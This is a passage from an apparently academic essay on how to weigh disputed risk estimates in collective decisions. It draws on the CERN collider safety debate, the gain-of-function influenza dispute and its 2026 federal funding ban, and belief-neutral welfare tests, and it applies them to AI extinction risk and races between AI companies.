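The physicists' defenders point out that a black hole would kill them and their children too. That is a good reply to anyone who suspects them of recklessness, but physicists also have much more to gain from the collider than other people do, and so may accept a greater risk. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), gives an example. One of the models that the 1999 panel used for the New York collider put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, and the panel said this left "a comfortable margin of error". American agencies have generally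 considered a risk above one in 10,000 unacceptable even when it threatens only one person. (The panel's figure was a ceiling, and it had other reasons to think the true risk far lower.)

The formula for stakes separates these two effects. Suppose, as before, that everybody loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that the collider is worth 1 to a physicist and 0.01 to an ordinary citizen. The physicist breaks even at a risk of about one in 100 and the citizen at about one in 10,000. The physicist's wish to see the collider run might distort her estimate of the risk. Even if it doesn't, she may call the risk insignificant because it is below her own break-even point, which is a hundred times the citizen's.

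An expert-estimate rule needs only a probability, but CERN's scientists avoided giving one. Johnson reports that Ellis spoke approvingly of a "not-talking-about-probability mode", and that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small. Giddings and Mangano concluded in their paper that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". A government would have to decide what number that phrase meant before using it to calculate anyone's weight.

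### Questions a judge could answer

Johnson proposes that judges examine the safety assessment and the people who made it instead of trying to settle the physics. His 2009 article has four lines of inquiry, and the 2021 one adds a fifth, about fraud:

- Is the underlying theory new, or still changing quickly? The argument that colliders could not make a dangerous black hole had gone through three versions in nine years.
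- How likely is a mistake, given the number of assumptions, the complexity of the calculations and the sources of the data? For five of the eight white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument, the observations came from a single paper.
- Do the scientists' culture and psychology make it hard to take a danger seriously? People who have given years to a machine may not be able to believe that it could kill everyone.
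- Are the assessors independent of the people who want the experiment?
- Could anyone have lied or faked results? Johnson sees no sign of this in CERN's safety work.

A judge could answer these questions, but the answers would only help decide how far to trust an assurance, not how large the danger is. The collider does badly on several of them, though it was very probably safe. Ellis told Cartlidge that he didn't see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, another physicist, feared that a project's fate might depend on "a silver tongue". CERN's spokesman pointed out that the panel's report had been peer-reviewed and that the committee that endorsed it included outside scientists.

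Ellis also called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument refutes every new speculation, but an outsider could fairly wonder whether the panel had ever considered a different conclusion.

Johnson thinks the odds of disaster are slim and takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. Poor answers to his questions seem a better reason to get a second assessment than to halt a project. The physicist Adrian Kent has suggested that experts with no stake in an experiment should assess it well in advance, after people have agreed on how much risk is acceptable. That would address both ways an expert's interest matters.

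### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even an assessor with no stake in the experiment can make a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility matters more than anything else when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is

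P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Say there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, and the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated.

Serious flaws are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every life sciences journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted. An influential safety argument for the New York collider had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

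That collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap that the experts had missed in the case for its safety. The case relied on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. But if they had, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival doesn't show that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the gap turned out not to matter.

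The formula's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would stay at about one in a billion. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. Several independent arguments also help, because all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing them, but do not think the 2008 report should settle the question.

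Their correction changes voting weights slightly. At an official estimate of zero, a person with nothing to gain from the collider would have no vote. Raising the estimate to one in a million gives that person a weight of 0.0001, about a hundredth of the weight of a citizen who would gain slightly.

### Could two people have stopped it?

Under the own-estimate rule, Wagner and Sancho would have had far more influence. Suppose, for illustration, that each put the risk at 10 per cent and valued the collider at 0.01, as other citizens did. Each would expect 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 100, or about −10, and cast about 10 votes to halt it. A citizen who was sure the collider was safe would cast 0.01 votes in favour. In a town of 2,000, Wagner and Sancho could narrowly outvote everyone else. In a worldwide vote, they would win if about one person in a thousand shared their estimate.

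If the collider were worth nothing to anybody, people who thought it safe would have no weight, and a single voter who put the risk at one in a trillion could halt it.

Johnson likewise warns that if judges chose caution whenever the science was too hard for them, "frivolous objectors" could halt any sufficiently complicated experiment. Ord and colleagues think their own argument would not go so far as to forbid even dropping a pencil. They reason that nobody can describe how a falling pencil might destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding it, and the two risks cancel out.

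This reply would not have been enough to dismiss the collider case, because theorists had described how a black hole might form. It also doesn't defend the own-estimate rule, which would give a person who sincerely feared pencils as much weight as one who feared colliders. Somebody would have to decide which fears were plausible enough to count, and for particle physics that would have to be physicists, though this is an easier question than how likely the disaster was.

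The expert-estimate rule would have given Wagner and Sancho the same weight as any other citizen, and physicists far more. At an official estimate of zero, a physicist has a weight of 1 and a citizen 0.01, so the 10,000 or so experimental physicists involved with CERN would have had as much voting weight as a million citizens. That would still be a tiny share of a worldwide vote, but their own colleagues would have produced the estimate that gave them the extra weight.

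Giving everyone an equal vote might also have stopped the collider. In a talk at CERN, Ellis mentioned a poll in which most people thought the collider was not worth the risk.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

AI developers also assess the risks of their own work, and the theory behind their assurances is new and changing quickly. They would probably do no better than CERN did on Johnson's questions. But AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because the experiment has not already happened billions of times in nature.

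Experts also disagree far more about AI than they did about the collider. The collider's scientific critics were few, and most particle physicists put the risk at or very near zero. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) notes that leading AI scientists in universities and industry worry about extinction, while other major figures in the field dismiss the idea. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He accepts that this principle could prohibit almost anything if somebody claimed a large enough disaster, and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

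Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38 per cent, is 38,000 times that rate, and the AI experts' 3 per cent is 300,000 times. His limit leaves out benefits, and a voter in the earlier example, who values success at 5, would accept a risk of up to 4.8 per cent. Even so, neither group's median is small enough to dismiss as physicists dismissed the risk of a black hole.

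The possibility of a flawed argument therefore matters less for most AI estimates. The allowance for error that turned one in a billion into one in a million would lower an estimate of 3 per cent only to 2.997 per cent. It would greatly change only estimates that are close to zero because of a single argument.

Interests are also harder to sort out in AI. Nearly all the collider experts had reason to want the same answer, while some AI experts earn their living by building the technology and others by warning about it. Even a warning from inside a company may serve the company's interest, since critics such as the editors of *Nature*, whom Price disputes, suspect that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment. Excluding everyone with an interest would have left hardly any collider experts. It would probably leave some AI experts, but there is no reason to expect them to agree.

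A small minority would also find it harder to block an AI project than the collider if people expected to benefit from the AI project. If success is worth 5 to everyone, people who put the risk at 10 per cent would have to make up about 48 per cent of voters to outvote people who were certain it was safe, compared with one in a thousand for the collider.

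## Gain-of-function research: a commissioned assessment of a disputed risk

Unlike CERN's physicists, who avoided giving a probability of disaster, both sides in a dispute over experiments on dangerous viruses gave one. The US government then paid an outside company to make a separate assessment. This is roughly the neutral-estimate rule, under which the estimate comes from somebody who belongs to neither side.

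Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters hope it will show which natural viruses could start a pandemic and how to prepare. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* describes how the argument intensified in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. H5N1 kills about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but does not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier told a reporter that the new virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

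### Two estimates 40 million times apart

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic from accident records and outbreak models. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would set off a global spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

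They called the calculation illustrative, and its result depends heavily on the choice of data. Their alternative source recorded about one infection for every 100 full-time worker-years in laboratories at one government institute. At that rate, the risk for a laboratory with ten full-time workers would be about 50 times higher than in their calculation.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that averages from other laboratories are a poor guide to the risk at his, which has much stricter safeguards. He started from the same American record and lowered the risk estimate step by step. For his facility, which ten people could enter, he expected an infection to occur and spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure. The table breaks down the difference.

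| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and only his ten workers | 14 | The record is too short, and many people with access rarely work there |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The accident record already reflects vaccination |
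| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The accident record already reflects prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, if the drugs and vaccine work at all |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number has no data behind it |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This contradicts the reason for doing the experiments |

Fouchier assumed three of these numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, without a direct measurement. Together they account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two sides' estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

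### What counts as evidence

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safeguard works, but thought it reasonable to assume a large effect and called his figures conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, thought that when a mistake could kill millions, an unmeasured effect should not count as a large reduction in risk. They agreed that an assessment should give some credit for extra safeguards, and wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

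They also disagreed about what the absence of viral infections shows. None of the four American infections involved a virus, so Fouchier put the rate of viral infections below one in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that finding none is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, not much less than the 0.2 per cent they had used. Laboratories often fail to report infections, and viruses had infected laboratory workers in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three outbreaks of SARS that began in laboratories in 2003 and 2004.

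Multiplying the risk reductions from separate safeguards works only if the safeguards fail independently, and several of Fouchier's depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in a hundred went unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together could not cut the risk by more than a factor of 100, even if they always worked in the other ninety-nine cases. In Fouchier's figures, they cut it by a factor of at least 500. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories without realising what it was, so precautions in those laboratories would not have protected people in the laboratories that received it.

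Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments can greatly raise Fouchier's estimate. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that he has overlooked something, and the risk in that case is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the overall risk is about one in 10 million a year. That is tiny, but more than 3,000 times his estimate.

The factor of 2 is the smallest in the table, but it affects the benefits of the research as well as the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only one in four of the altered viruses would be dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still consider exceptionally high. But health officials who used the experiments to identify dangerous natural viruses would be wrong at least three times in four. In the formula for stakes, the assumption that lowers p therefore also lowers B. A planner who took a low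 p from one expert and a high B from another could be relying on incompatible claims about the same virus.

### The pause and the commissioned assessment

In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked researchers who were already funded to pause voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and noted that it affected 18 of more than 250 projects on these viruses funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They wanted people with no clear personal stake to direct a quantitative risk assessment. That requirement would have excluded Fouchier, who worked in the field and declared NIH funding and a related patent. It might also have excluded Lipsitch and Inglesby, who already thought the balance of risks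 and benefits was "evidently unfavorable" for experiments to make bird flu more transmissible.

According to a draft report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2016), the NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research and supervised the firm under a framework that the board had written. The NIH also commissioned a separate ethical analysis. The agency had been paying for much of the disputed research, and it chose and oversaw the people who assessed it.

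Rocco Casagrande, lead author of Gryphon's 1,021-page report, described its method at a meeting in January 2016 (NSABB, 2016). For accidents, Gryphon modelled the chance of an infection, the chance that the outbreak would escape local control, and the consequences if it did. Gryphon mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating how likely a pandemic was. It assessed theft and sabotage partly in numbers and partly in words, and the benefits only in words.

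This approach produced some useful results. Gryphon found that a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. It judged theft and sabotage at least as serious as accidents. It also found that some gain-of-function research was essential, for example to make enough effective vaccine against seasonal flu.

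But a planner can't get a weighting estimate from a comparison alone. If an altered virus is ten times as dangerous as a natural one, the planner still needs to know how dangerous the natural one is before calculating anyone's stake.

Gryphon did give a few absolute figures, reluctantly. Undark reports that Gryphon expected an accidental infection in an American influenza or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that the infection would lead to a pandemic. Together, these figures put the chance of a pandemic starting this way in the United States at 0.05 to 0.13 per cent a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes a wider range from the same report, 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. The paper then doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent.

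Either way, the commissioned figure, though independent of both sides, is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. In 2017, 14 laboratories worldwide were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread between mammals. If all of them were as safe as Fouchier thought his own was, their combined risk would be about 0.00000004 per cent a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, it would be 0.14 to 1.4 per cent. The comparison is rough, since Gryphon's figures cover other viruses and only American laboratories, but no plausible adjustment would put its estimate halfway between the two.

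### Neither side accepted it

At the January meeting, Inglesby objected that Gryphon had used the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people, as its main comparison. A new virus could look acceptable next to that and still be terrible. He also thought Gryphon had overstated the benefits, and that its assessment of them mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. Gryphon had asked to interview scientists who used only safer alternatives, but few responded, and everyone it did interview used both the alternatives and gain-of-function methods.

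Fouchier objected that the absolute risk remained hypothetical, because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses, and that Gryphon had ignored the extra safeguards in laboratories like his. So a year after their exchange, he and Inglesby still disagreed about much the same things. The board's working group called the assessment thorough and rigorous, but regretted that there was so little accident data and found the risks and benefits hard to compare.

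Outsiders had little chance to check the work. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment and examined only the chapter on accidents. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised the board, told Undark that Gryphon had been conscientious but the result was "essentially unauditable". Casagrande came to regret the report's length. "We wrote the Bible," he said, meaning anyone could find a passage in it to support their case.

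He also thought there was too little data to estimate the absolute risk, partly because the United States had no comprehensive system for tracking laboratory accidents. Klotz disagreed and estimated a 2.37 per cent chance that laboratories like Fouchier's would start a pandemic over five years.

The assessment helped separate the dangerous experiments from the rest. The board's working group concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed additional oversight, which was compatible with much of what both sides had been saying. The assessment had less effect on the original dispute, which was about that subset.

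### From case-by-case review to a ban

The NIH resumed funding in 2017. Health officials reviewed the risks and benefits of each proposal in private. Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy, told Undark that the new process was not very different from the old one and wondered whether the whole exercise had been a "fig leaf" for a decision already made. The outcome is consistent with that suspicion, but also with the board's view that most of the research was safe and a few proposals needed closer scrutiny.

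Policy has since moved sharply the other way. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the earlier review system with a ban on federal funding for such research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

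The ban applies if an experiment has a substantial risk of making a microbe more dangerous in one of seven ways and "could" have serious consequences for society. It does not rest on a new estimate of the risk, and nobody has to calculate how likely the microbe is to escape, which is what Fouchier and his critics mainly disagreed about. A laboratory as safe as Fouchier said his was would therefore face the same restrictions as a less safe one. In the terms of the all-affected principle, the policy is based mostly on possible effects rather than probable ones.

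Probability still matters for borderline projects, which an independent body must review to make sure they fall outside the ban. A project is borderline if relevant experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it "highly unlikely". The policy gives no number for either phrase. It also says that any contribution to medical treatments should be weighed against the harm, but doesn't explain how this fits with a ban.

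Scientists have criticised the vagueness. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that stopping research could leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

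Members of the new review body must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names. But the agencies that fund the research set up the body, just as the NIH chose Gryphon. A separate proposal may do more to improve future estimates. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) published draft rules that would require institutions to report accidents on a standard template, including every incident at the two highest levels of containment. If laboratories comply, the next assessor will at least have better data on how often accidents happen.

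### Could anyone have chosen a neutral figure?

One might try to avoid choosing an assessor by averaging the two sides' estimates. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is 0.1 per cent a year, and Fouchier's estimate is one in 33 billion. Their ordinary average is 0.05 per cent, half the critics' figure. Their geometric mean is about one in 6 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the ordinary average, so the choice of average settles much of the dispute. Averaging also invites exaggeration. If Fouchier had counted one more safeguard that cut his estimate by a factor of 100, the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, while the ordinary average would barely have changed.

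Using the whole range of risk estimates avoids having to choose one. But this range is so wide that it would leave most people's stakes undetermined unless there were a formal test for deciding what to do when different estimates give different answers.

Commissioning an assessment seems better than averaging the estimates, because an assessor can examine the reasons behind each one. This assessment might have worked better if both sides had helped choose the assessor and agreed in advance what would count as evidence of how well a safeguard works. For example, Fouchier and his critics could have agreed to accept the results of a trial of quarantine procedures. They might still have disagreed about accidents that nobody had thought to test for.

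### People in other countries

Most of the people an escaped virus could kill had no part in the research or in assessing its risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby's expected death toll, averaged over a world population of 7 billion, gives each person between a 1 in 3.5 million and a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying because of one laboratory's work in a single year. More than nine in ten of those people live outside the United States.

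At the January meeting, Steve Eubank, who models epidemics, pointed out that the whole world bears the risk of a pandemic, while the benefits of the research may not reach everyone. Gryphon found, for example, that a flu virus resistant to antiviral drugs would make an outbreak worse only in rich countries with stockpiles of the drugs, because people elsewhere didn't have the drugs anyway.

Suppose a year of one laboratory's research lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a million in countries that can use the results, and does nothing for people elsewhere. If Fouchier is right about the risk, a person in a country that benefits has more than 100,000 times as much at stake as a person elsewhere, so people in countries that benefit get nearly all the say. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the two have almost the same stake, and both would be better off without the research.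 An official estimate would therefore determine how much say people in poorer countries get, although they did not help choose the body that produced it.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international rules existed for deciding whether such experiments should go ahead. The 2026 policy encourages other countries to stop these experiments too, but offers those countries no role in reviewing American research. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought every country should have a right to know about this work elsewhere. But they wrote that a government usually finds out when a journal publishes the results, after the researchers have taken the risk.

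## A bet over a pillow: judging by every estimate people hold

The commissioned assessment of gain-of-function research did not produce a risk figure that both sides accepted. A planner could instead judge each option by every estimate people hold. Economists who study financial markets have a formal test for this, which they explain with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson.

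In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) describe a $100 bet over whether a pillow's filling is natural or artificial. Joe is 90 per cent sure that it is natural, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is artificial. To settle the bet they have to cut the pillow open, which ruins it, and the winner will pay $50 for a new one. Each man believes he has a 90 per cent chance of ending up $50 ahead and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100, so both expect to gain $35 and want to bet.

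The bet only moves $100 from one man to the other and destroys a good pillow, so together they are certain to lose $50, whatever the odds of either man winning. By Joe's estimate of those odds, his expected gain is $35 and Bob's expected loss is $85. By Bob's estimate, these are reversed. If the odds are even, each man's expected loss is $25.

Changing the weights of their votes would not stop the bet, because both men would vote for it under all three rules. Under the own-estimate rule, it would pass by 70 votes to none. Detecting the problem requires a test of the options themselves.

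### The belief-neutral test

Brunnermeier and colleagues count any belief held by somebody in the group as reasonable, along with any weighted average of those beliefs. They call an option inefficient if it is inefficient under every reasonable belief, and efficient if it is efficient under every one. To apply this test, the planner has to know that somebody is wrong but doesn't have to know who is right.

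The simpler version of the test adds up people's expected gains using the same belief for everyone, then repeats the sum for every other reasonable belief. If the only uncertainty is whether one event happens, the total rises or falls in a straight line as the probability changes, so checking the lowest and highest estimates is enough.

A second version doesn't require deciding how much each person's gains should count. It tests whether, under each belief, some other arrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. By Joe's belief, the bet transfers $80 on average from Bob to Joe. If Bob instead gave Joe the $80 and they kept the pillow, both would be better off than if they bet. By Bob's belief, the same is true with the names reversed.

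The test can also support safety rules. Suppose motorists agree on how many accidents there will be, but each expects them to happen to other people. None wears a seat belt, although each can see that the average motorist should. Brunnermeier and colleagues judge a seat-belt law only by beliefs that fit the agreed accident rate, and by those beliefs the law can make people better off.

AI developers could be in the same position. Suppose ten developers agree that exactly one of them will have an accident costing it 100 units, but each is sure it will be one of the others. A precaution that prevents the accident costs each developer 5. None will pay for it voluntarily, but requiring all ten to take it costs 50 in total and prevents a loss of 100, whichever developer is at risk.

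The test gives an answer in these cases because people disagree about who will win or lose but agree about the total. Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider a version where the men disagree about the total. Suppose Bob is 90 per cent sure the pillow is poisonous, and getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open loses $35 on average by Joe's belief and gains $85 by Bob's, so the test gives no answer. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise that in such cases regulators "avoid any market intervention", which here means letting the men bet.

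### Agreement for opposite reasons

In economics, the Pareto principle is that if everybody prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this principle, which usually seems harmless, fails when people agree for conflicting reasons.

Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions, across a river from a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people want one. One group welcomes the bridge because it expects so many goods, people and techniques to come in that the old way of life will disappear. The other group treasures the old way of life, and expects the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should give this agreement no weight.

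He argues that an observer needs a reason to prefer the bridge. People's preference for it is not itself a reason, because preferences can rest on mere tastes or on consequences nobody has thought through. The observer therefore has to look at people's reasons, which point in opposite directions. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer can favour it only after siding with one of the groups.

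*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar disagreement over renovating a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town supports the work because it expects crowds of tourists, and the other half because it expects a more pleasant mall without them. Everyone can work out that half the town will be unhappy with the result, and they disagree only about which half. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a grimmer example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

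A race between two AI companies could have the same structure. Suppose each company is 90 per cent sure it would win, the winner would take 100 from the loser, and each would lose 25 to accidents and wasted work. Each expects to gain 55, so both prefer racing to developing the system jointly, but together they are certain to lose 50. If both companies accept the figure of 25, the race fails the belief-neutral test regardless of who would win.

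One could object that adults are entitled to act on their own beliefs, as they are on their own tastes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, reply that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, and that Joe and Bob can't both be right. They add that even someone who defends a person's right to bet on her own beliefs would hardly extend that right to a pension fund betting other people's savings. An AI company that puts the public at risk is more like the pension fund than like Joe.

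### Why beliefs and values can't simply be combined

A group might hope to avoid these problems by first agreeing on a compromise belief and then acting on it. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this cannot work in general. Their group decides as a rational individual would, by choosing whatever has the highest expected value. They set four conditions:

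- The group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs.
- Its values depend only on its members' values.
- If the members all share a belief, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses an option if everybody would prefer another.

The only way to meet all four is to take the group's belief from one member and ignore the rest.

A simple bet shows roughly why. Joe puts the chance of a natural filling at 90 per cent, Bob puts it at 10, and the group settles on 50. Suppose the two men can bet $100 at even odds, with no pillow to replace but a fee of $1 each. Each man expects to gain $79 by his own belief but to lose $1 by the group's, so the group refuses a bet both men want, however it balances their interests. The same problem arises for any group belief between theirs if the odds match that belief and the fee is small enough. A belief outside their range fails because it contradicts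 something both men accept. The group can therefore adopt only Joe's belief or Bob's.

Even if the group adopts one man's belief, it may not do what both men want. By Joe's belief, Joe gains $35 from the original bet and Bob loses $85, so the group would approve it only if it weighted Joe's dollars at least 2.4 times as heavily as Bob's.

The theorem implies that a government with one official estimate will sometimes have to overrule a unanimous public. But people agree on the bets in this argument for conflicting reasons, and Mongin thinks such agreement should carry no weight. He points out that the proof of a closely related theorem needs at least one case of this kind. If the group ignores these cases, the contradiction disappears, and the group can combine beliefs without a dictator.

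Gilboa and Schmeidler had already worked out one such rule with Dov Samet in 2004. As Gilboa and colleagues recount, if a group has to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree on the relevant probabilities, it should average both their values and their beliefs. They think this suits decisions a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war. Whether to build an AI system that could kill everybody seems to be another such decision.

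### The no-betting condition

Gilboa and colleagues propose a smaller change to the Pareto principle for choices that people can make separately, such as financial trades. Under their version, one option is better than another if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is also some single belief, which none of them has to hold, under which they would all prefer it.

The second requirement separates bets from useful deals. Suppose a computer scientist is 90 per cent sure that her company will succeed, and an investor puts the chance at 30 per cent. He puts up $1 million in return for half the profit, which will be $10 million if the company succeeds. If it fails, he loses his money. They disagree about the odds, but the deal doesn't depend on that, since both gain on average at any probability above one in six. In the pillow bet, Joe gains on average only if the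 chance of a natural filling is above two in three, and Bob only if it is below one in three, so no single probability would make both men want to bet.

A pure bet always fails. To prove this, suppose that everybody starts with a fixed amount of money, nobody likes risk for its own sake, and the bet creates no new wealth. If everyone preferred to bet under the same belief, each person's expected wealth would have to rise under that belief. Total expected wealth would then rise too, which is impossible because the bet only moves money around.

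Gilboa and colleagues also give a way to check more complicated deals. It can be explained with a game in which Ann names a possible state of the world, Ben names a person, and Ann receives whatever that person would gain from the deal in that state. Ann can choose states at random and come out ahead on average, whomever Ben names, exactly when there is a single belief by which everyone gains. The minimax theorem, a basic result about such games, implies that she can do this exactly when every weighted average of people's gains is positive in at least one state. Weighting Joe and Bob equally gives an average loss of $25 whatever is in the pillow, so the bet fails.

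A weakness of the condition is that any belief can satisfy it, including one that everybody rejects. Gilboa and colleagues admit that adding a remote possibility in which a deal brings everyone "eternal bliss" would make the deal acceptable. This is a serious problem for AI, because some people do expect something close to that. If the two racing companies can point to a conceivable future in which the race makes everyone immortal, the race meets the condition, even if both consider that future impossible.

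The belief-neutral test avoids this by using only the range of beliefs people hold. Gilboa and colleagues prefer not to restrict the range, because when people disagree, some of them must be wrong and all of them may be. A practical advantage of their condition is that a regulator can apply it without knowing what anyone believes, so nobody can affect the result by lying about her beliefs.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter rule, under which everyone must prefer the option whichever person's beliefs are used to judge it. Some people, such as sceptics who refuse to put a number on AI risk, have no exact probability. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original condition may be too narrow for them. Letting people state a range of probabilities does not remove the difficulty either,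 since Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that spurious agreement can arise even when everyone has the same range.

Blume and colleagues are dissatisfied with both tests. They call belief-neutral rankings "incredibly incomplete", and note that the no-betting condition can rank one option above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third. They see no compelling way to judge people's welfare when their beliefs differ.

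### What the tests can decide about AI

In the example vote on an AI project, everybody gains 5 from success and loses 100 in a catastrophe, so the project breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 4.8 per cent. The sceptics put that probability at 0.1 per cent and the concerned voters put it at 25 per cent. Going ahead is better by the sceptics' estimate and worse by the concerned voters', so the belief-neutral test is inconclusive. The no-betting condition doesn't help either, because it applies only when everyone already prefers the same option.

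The disagreement is like the one over the poisonous pillow. The two sides disagree about whether the project is good for everybody, and are not betting on which of them will gain at the other's expense.

If success were worth more than about 33 to everyone, going ahead would be better by every estimate of the risk up to 25 per cent. Jones's model gives a value of about 41 if AI speeds up growth and halves mortality, so people who accepted that figure could approve the project without resolving their dispute about the risk. The test would reject the project only if success were worth less than about 0.1.

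But this depends on nobody holding a more extreme view. Some of those surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 95 per cent. If a voter put the risk of catastrophe that high, success would have to be worth 1,900 for the project to pass the test. One sincere pessimist, or someone pretending to be one, could therefore make the test inconclusive. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to exclude beliefs that she knows to be wrong, but in a dispute about AI, deciding which beliefs to exclude would mean taking a side.

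Their advice to leave things alone when the test gives no answer favors whichever side here is content with the default, because that side wins without having to persuade anyone. If a private company is already building the system, the work continues, while a public project that nobody has started stays unstarted.

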